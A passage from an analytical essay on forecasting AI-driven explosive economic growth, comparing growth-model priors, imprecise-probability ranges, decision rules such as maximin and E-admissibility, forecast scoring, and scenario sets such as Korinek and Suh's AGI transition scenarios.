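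The same project treated population differently. Nine demographers reviewed a statistical forecast whose 95% range for world fertility in 2300 went no lower than 1.66 children per woman, and they suggested 1.2 as a more plausible lower limit. In response, the researchers added a random component to the fertility model so that it could produce lower values. Adding acceleration to a growth model would be a similar change.

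### A sketch for AI-driven growth

Growth theory could supply the prior for the acceleration parameter that Davidson suggested adding to low-frequency models, and the prior could depend on how much work machines do. A simple version has four parts:

1. **A trend equation.** Each year the growth rate rises by a proportion equal to *B* times itself, plus a random shock. With *B* at zero, growth has no tendency to speed up.
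2. **A path for automation.** This gives the date when machines take over most work, drawn from forecasts of AI progress.
3. **A prior for *B*.** Before that date it is centred near zero, in line with the record since 1900. Afterwards it is centred on the growth model's prediction. If machines do all the research, the small growth model gives 0 when a 1% increase in machines raises output by 0.67%, 0.09 when it raises output by 0.8%, and 0.2 when it raises output by 1%.
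4. **A prior for a one-off jump.** *B* alone would miss the rise in growth when machines start to build more machines.

The forecaster then runs the model many times and counts how often growth passes 30% before 2100. Suppose, with invented numbers, that growth just after automation is 4% with a probability of 50%, 10% with a probability of 30%, and 30% with a probability of 20%. Ignoring random shocks, growth reaches 30% in these years:

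| Growth just after automation | Automation in 2045, *B* = 0.2 | Automation in 2045, *B* = 0.09 | Automation in 2070, *B* = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 2153 | 2286 | 2178 |
| 10% | 2078 | 2119 | 2103 |
| 30% | 2045 | 2045 | 2070 |
| Chance of explosive growth by 2100 | 50% | 20% | 20% |

In this model, the chance of explosive growth given AI depends on when AI arrives, unlike in Davidson's formula. A delay from 2045 to 2070 lowers that chance from 50% to 20%. The model also gives a growth rate for every year, which forecasters can compare with new data.

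A single model still needs weights, but they are set in the priors. A prior that gives *B* a 50% chance of being 0 after automation and a 50% chance of being 0.2 is exactly a linear pool of two versions of the model, while a bell curve centred on 0.1 would repeat the mistake of averaging growth rates. The table of combined estimates for *B* has a similar fault, because it mixes a figure for the last two centuries with a figure for a fully automated economy, and the values in between describe neither.

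### A λ fitted to stable decades

Past output contains very little information about *B*. If growth is 3% and *B* is 0.2, growth reaches only 3.2% after ten years, while ordinary shocks move it by 1.5 points a year. The prior would therefore determine most of the forecast. Even in Del Negro and Schorfheide's data, the fit hardly distinguished a λ of 0.5 from a λ of 2. Applied to *B*, those two values give waits of 346 and 209 years.

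More data of the same kind would not help choose between growth models that disagree only about full automation, because the models would generate the same artificial data for the past and get the same λ. A high λ would show that the theory describes the past economy well, but the models already agree about that economy.

Del Negro and Schorfheide tested their method on the Federal Reserve's shift, around 1979, to a stronger response to inflation. Using data up to mid-1979, they increased the central bank's response in the DSGE model from 1.1 to 1.8, meaning that it would eventually raise interest rates by 1.8 points for each extra point of inflation. With λ at zero, the change had no effect because the model is then a plain VAR, which contains no policy rule. With a positive λ, the model predicted steadier inflation, close to what followed, but it did not predict that output growth would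 also become steadier.

The test was easier than a forecast of AI-driven growth would be. The figure of 1.8 came from studies of the later period, so the researchers already knew how large the change had been. They also assumed that the DSGE model's errors before 1979 would stay the same afterwards. This is reasonable when one policy rule changes and the rest of the economy stays much as it was. Full automation would change how the economy produces goods, ideas and workers at once, so past errors would be a poor guide to the new ones.

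Differences between industries could give a forecaster some evidence from outside the old regime. Machines already do far more of the work in some industries than in others, and Jones and Tonetti's measurements go back to 1950. A forecaster could estimate how an industry's growth changes as machines take over its tasks and use the result to set the prior. But a highly automated industry still trades with an economy in which people do much of the work. The forecaster could learn from its data how automation affects one industry's productivity, but not what happens when higher output pays for more workers everywhere.

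## Reporting a range instead of one probability

Pooling rules and combined models both produce a single probability of explosive growth, which depends on weights or priors that past data cannot determine. A forecaster can instead report the range of probabilities that defensible choices give. For example, Davidson's formula gives 4% with his lowest estimate of the chance that advanced AI arrives in time and 54% with Cotra's highest. Davidson wrote that his 30% estimate might be 15% or 60% on another day.

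The main argument for a range is that a single figure doesn't show how much evidence supports it. Suppose one coin has landed heads in about half of a hundred tosses, and nobody has ever tossed a second coin, which may be biased. Most people would put the chance of heads at 50% for both, although they know far more about the first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) describes how to record this difference by assigning exactly 50% to the tested coin and a range of 0% to 100% to the untested one. Conflicting evidence can also produce a wide range, as it does for growth.

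The philosopher Isaac Levi applied this idea to disagreements within a group. As Elkin and Pettigrew explain, he thought that no single set of weights is uniquely rational when people disagree. He therefore thought the group should suspend judgement between all the possible weighted averages until further inquiry settles the matter.

### Sets of probabilities

Peter Walley's 1991 book *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities* is the standard reference for this approach. An imprecise probability is a set of probability distributions. In a growth forecast, the set could contain one distribution for each defensible choice of weights. The lower probability of an event is the smallest probability that any distribution in the set gives it, and the upper probability is the largest. If explosive growth has a probability range of 4% to 54%, the range for no explosive growth is 46% to 96%.

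Walley also interpreted the two limits as prices. Someone with this range would pay up to $4 for a ticket worth $100 if growth explodes, and would sell one for $54 or more. They need not trade at prices in between.

The forecaster updates every distribution in the set on new evidence. If the forecaster in the toy case from the first section allows any weight on the growth model from 0.2 to 0.5, the probability of explosive growth ranges from 6.8% to 15.5%. If growth then passes 5%, the range becomes 42.5% to 47.7%. It narrows because the evidence favours the growth model whatever its starting weight was.

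A forecaster who allows every weight from 0 to 1 cannot learn in this way. Even evidence that favoured one model by 54,000 to 1 would leave its weight anywhere between 0 and 1, because a weight of exactly 0 never rises. Philosophers call this belief inertia. Walley argued that ranges slightly short of complete ignorance can still give reasonable results. If the starting weights ran from 1% to 99%, the same evidence would raise the favoured model's lowest weight to 99.8%.

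The range also depends heavily on which forecasts the forecaster includes. An extra forecast can widen the range but never narrow it, and Elkin and Pettigrew point out that one extremist in a group can stretch it to 1–99%. The probabilities from the historical trends described earlier already run from practically zero to over 90%. A forecaster who doubts one of these trends can't give it a small weight and must include it fully or drop it. Deciding which forecasts are defensible is therefore as much a judgement as choosing weights.

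### A decision with a 10% threshold

Suppose a precaution costs 1 and prevents a loss of 10 if growth explodes. Its expected benefit exceeds its cost when the probability of explosive growth is above 10%. A range of 4% to 54% extends to both sides of that threshold, so the decision depends on how the user treats the range.

Maximin expected value compares the options by their worst-case expected value. Without the precaution, the worst case is a probability of 54%, which gives an expected loss of 5.4. With it, the loss is always 1, so the user buys the precaution.

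E-admissibility, which Levi proposed, allows any option that is best under at least one probability in the range. Doing nothing is better at 4%, where its expected loss is only 0.4, and the precaution is better at 54%, so the user may do either.

A user who takes the midpoint, 29%, expects the precaution to save 2.9 and buys it. Taking the geometric mean of the odds instead gives 18%. Both are above 10%, but if the precaution cost 2.5, the user would buy it at 29% but not at 18%.

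The table shows how the advice changes with the price:

| Cost of the precaution | Pays above | Maximin expected value | E-admissibility | Midpoint, 29% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 3% | Buy | Buy | Buy |
| 1 | 10% | Buy | Either | Buy |
| 4 | 40% | Buy | Either | Don't buy |
| 6 | 60% | Don't buy | Don't buy | Don't buy |

When the threshold lies outside the range, the choice of weights doesn't affect the decision. Better evidence can also shift the range so that it no longer includes the threshold. With Davidson's other inputs, the arrival forecasts from 2026 give a probability of 42% to 58%, and the precaution at a cost of 1 is worth buying across that whole range. If the forecaster also accepts a sceptic's 5% chance that advanced AI leads to explosive growth, the range again includes the 10% threshold.

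Maximin can treat a precaution and an investment differently even when they offer the same gains and losses relative to doing nothing. Suppose that an investment costing 1 pays out 10 if growth explodes, instead of preventing a loss of 10. Like the precaution, it leaves the investor 9 better off with explosive growth and 1 worse off without it. But the investment's worst case is now a probability of 4%, which gives an expected result of −0.6. Doing nothing gives 0, so maximin rejects the investment. Expected value and E-admissibility treat the two cases alike. Maximin suits someone whose main aim is to limit the damage in a disaster, but it can be a poor guide to opportunities.

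Maximin can even select an option that is never the best. *Decision Making under Uncertainty using Imprecise Probabilities* (Troffaes, 2018) gives an example with six bets on a coin whose chance of heads is between 28% and 70%. Maximin selects a bet that pays 2.35 whichever way the coin lands. E-admissibility excludes that bet because, at every probability in the range, some other bet pays more on average.

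A looser rule, maximality, excludes an option only if a single alternative is better at every probability in the range. Suppose a half-measure costs 0.7 and prevents 6 of the 10 in losses. The full precaution is better than the half-measure above 7.5%, and doing nothing is better than it below 11.7%, so the half-measure is never best and E-admissibility excludes it. Maximality allows it, because neither alternative is better across the whole range. Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues compare these rules in *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons* and note that all of them reject an option if another has a higher expected value under every probability in the set.

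### Paralysis, sure losses and scoring

Ranges often leave a user without an answer, as E-admissibility does for a precaution costing 1 or 4. The philosopher Jon Williamson calls this paralysis and considers it a flaw in the whole approach. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that people adopt ranges partly to represent options they can't rank. That doesn't help a government that must set a budget by a deadline. It is more practical to add a tie-breaker, such as applying maximin only to the options that E-admissibility allows. In the precaution example, this means buying the precaution.

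Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, argues that a perfectly rational person would never hold a range of probabilities for an event. Suppose a bookmaker offers two bets on the same event, one after the other. Bet A loses $10 if the event happens and wins $15 if it doesn't. Bet B wins $15 if the event happens and loses $10 if it doesn't. Taking both guarantees a profit of $5. Someone whose range is 10% to 80% may refuse Bet A, because it is a bad bet if the probability is above 60%, and then refuse Bet B, because it is a bad bet if the probability is below 40%, giving up a guaranteed $5.

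Governments could make the same mistake about growth. Suppose a government can make the investment described above, which gains 9 with explosive growth and loses 1 without it. It can also build a railway that gains 1.5 without explosive growth and loses 1.5 with it, because new technology makes the railway obsolete. With a range of 4% to 54%, officials can refuse the investment because the probability may be below 10%, and refuse the railway because it may be above 50%. Doing both would have gained 7.5 with explosive growth and 0.5 without it.

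Using the midpoint would prevent this, but Elga thinks it defeats the purpose of having a range. With a range of 10% to 80%, a ticket that pays $100 would be worth exactly $45. If the evidence is too vague to support a probability of exactly 45%, it is also too vague to support that price. He also rejects rules that require people to take Bet B because they refused Bet A. The possible winnings from Bet B are the same whether or not anyone offered Bet A, so someone who cares only about money has no reason to treat the two situations differently.

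In *Unsharp sharpness*, Sahlin and Weirich defend maximin against this argument. According to the encyclopedia, Elga has accepted that one kind of rule for ranges forbids refusing both bets. Maximin avoids the mistake if the user plans ahead. A government that has made the investment would also build the railway, because that raises its worst expected result from −0.6 to 0.78. If it refused the investment, it would refuse the railway too and end up with 0. A government that plans ahead therefore makes the investment, because 0.78 is better than 0.

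Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, also argue that people who use probability ranges can make reasonable sequences of decisions. But the risk in Elga's argument is real for large organisations, where separate offices may each rely on whichever end of the range suits them. Organisations can avoid this by planning related decisions together or agreeing on one probability for all of them.

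Ranges are also hard to score. The usual penalty for a probability forecast, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The penalty is strictly proper: only an honest forecast gets the lowest expected penalty. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (2011), in *Forecasting with Imprecise Probabilities*, extend it to ranges by using the upper probability if the event happens and the lower one if it doesn't:

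| Forecast | Penalty if growth explodes | Penalty if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.49 | 0.09 |
| 4% to 54% | 0.21 | 0.002 |
| 0% to 100% | 0 | 0 |

The least informative forecast gets a perfect score. Seidenfeld and colleagues prove that no single-number penalty can be strictly proper for ranges. They construct a strictly proper penalty for forecasters who use maximin, but it consists of several numbers compared in order of priority.

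*Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (Singh, Chau and Muandet, 2025) proposes another solution. The person using the forecast tells the forecaster the probability that they will use each of several rules for turning the range into a decision. This gives the forecaster a reason to report their true range. If the user announced a single fixed rule, such as taking the midpoint, any range with the right midpoint would score equally well. Scoring matters little for a growth forecast that nobody can check until 2100, but it matters for the AI forecasts that go into it, some of which people can check within a year or two.

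A range still involves some arbitrary precision, because the forecaster has to justify a lower limit of 4% instead of 3%. Giving a probability to each point in the range doesn't avoid this, because averaging over those probabilities produces a single number again.

### Scenarios without probabilities

A scenario set describes several possible futures without assigning them probabilities. The best-known example is the shared socioeconomic pathways used in climate research, whose creators deliberately left probabilities out. The five pathways describe how population, technology, trade and inequality might develop up to 2100, with growth projections for each. World output grows by roughly 1.5% a year in the slowest-growing pathway, in which countries turn inwards, and by about 3% in the fastest, which relies on fossil fuels.

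After the United Nations' climate panel published an earlier set of unweighted scenarios in 2000, the climate scientist Stephen Schneider objected that users would assign their own probabilities, with less knowledge than the people who wrote the scenarios. Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who had worked on the scenarios, replied that future emissions depend on choices people have not yet made. They thought probabilities would make expert opinion look more solid than it was.

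Later experience partly supports Schneider. Many studies treated the highest-emissions scenario as the expected outcome without climate policy, which the climate researchers Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters criticised as misleading in 2020. Some uses also require probabilities. The social cost of carbon is an average over possible futures, so Rennert and colleagues could not have estimated it from unweighted pathways.

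Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, apply the same approach to advanced AI. They assume that machines can do ever more complex tasks, and that the hardest tasks people do may or may not have a limit. The scenarios differ in how many very complex tasks there are:

- **Business as usual:** Machines keep automating a constant share of the remaining tasks and never finish. Growth is about 2% a year, according to *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024), and wages keep rising.
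- **Baseline AGI:** Machines can do every task within 20 years.
- **Aggressive AGI:** Machines can do every task within five years.
- **Partial automation:** Machines quickly take over many tasks, but a long tail of harder ones remains. Wages collapse and later recover.

Korinek and Suh find that full automation can make growth ten times faster than under business as usual, especially in the aggressive scenario. That is around 20% a year, still below the usual threshold for explosive growth. Wages collapse as the economy approaches full automation. Korinek and Suh take their timelines of 5 and 20 years to full automation from a range the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton gave in 2023, and they do not say how likely any scenario is. They also show that scarce natural resources could halt growth, while automated research could make it accelerate without limit.

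Wynne and Derr give a simpler set of scenarios in *Advances in AI will boost productivity, living standards over time*, published by the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas in June 2025. They project American income per head to 2050 by extending its 1.9% annual growth since 1870. In the scenario they call more reasonable, AI raises annual growth by 0.3 percentage points for a decade. They also draw two hypothetical lines for a "singularity", in which AI surpasses human intelligence. Income shoots upwards in one because scarcity ends, and falls to zero in the other because AI wipes out humanity.

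Wynne and Derr see little evidence for putting much weight on the two extreme lines, which is a rough judgement of probability, though they give no number. Their preferred scenario comes from the bottom of Goldman Sachs's range of estimates, which runs from 0.3 to 3 percentage points with a median of 1.5. An extra 0.3 points a year for ten years would make income in 2050 about 3% higher than on the old trend, and an extra 1.5 points about 16% higher.

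The extreme lines attracted much of the attention. According to Moneywise, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark shared the chart, and Deutsche Bank's Jim Reid based a note to clients on it. Richey complains in *Even the Fed Has Caught the Singularity Bug* that neither line is based on a model or data. That is a fair criticism of the lines as forecasts, although Wynne and Derr label them hypothetical.

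O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, draw five paths for world income per head up to 2050, each from a different study. The low paths come from studies in which AI has only marginal effects or adds a few percent to output over a decade. The extreme paths show an "intelligence explosion" and human extinction. They assign no probabilities to the paths, and they build each one from the average yearly growth rate its study implies. A constant average can hide a late burst of explosive growth, as the 80-year averages described earlier do.

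The growth figures in these sets are hard to compare because they cover different things:

| Scenario set | What it measures | Slow growth | Fast growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate pathways | World output to 2100 | About 1.5% a year | About 3% a year |
| Korinek and Suh, 2024 | Output during automation | About 2% a year | Around 20% a year |
| Wynne and Derr, 2025 | American income per head to 2050 | 1.9% a year | 2.2% for a decade, or a hypothetical line with no stated rate |
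| O'Neill and colleagues, 2026 | World income per head to 2050 | Little change from trend | Explosive |
| Jones and Tonetti, 2026 | American economy | 2.5% in 2075 | Nearly 10% by 2040 |

Karger and colleagues' survey differs from all of these because respondents gave a probability for each scenario as well as a growth forecast.

### Which form suits which use

Scenarios are most useful for testing plans. A government that relies on income tax can see from Korinek and Suh's paper that its revenue might collapse while output grows rapidly. It can look for cheap ways to fix this weakness without knowing how likely that outcome is. Scenarios can also separate outcomes that a single probability combines. For example, "no explosive growth" includes both another century of 2% growth and human extinction, which call for very different preparations.

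A range shows whether a decision depends on disputed weights. It can also help direct research, since refining an estimate is of little use if no plausible change to it would alter what anyone does.

People need a single probability when they have to decide how much to spend, not just whether to act. Suppose that spending *x* on preparation saves 10√*x* if growth explodes. The best amount to spend is then 25*p*², where *p* is the probability of explosive growth, which gives 0.04 at a probability of 4% and 7.3 at 54%. E-admissibility would allow any amount in between, so the budget could vary 180-fold. The midpoint probability of 29% gives a budget of 2.1. People also need a single probability to compare preparation with other uses of the money, or to use the forecast in a calculation that averages over possible futures.

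Forecasters can publish a single number along with the range and the inputs behind it, as Davidson did. The precaution that costs 1 is worth buying whether the probability is 15%, 30% or 60%, so his doubts about his estimate would not affect that decision. If it cost 2, it would not be worth buying at 15%, and the buyer would have to decide how much weight to give his lowest figure.
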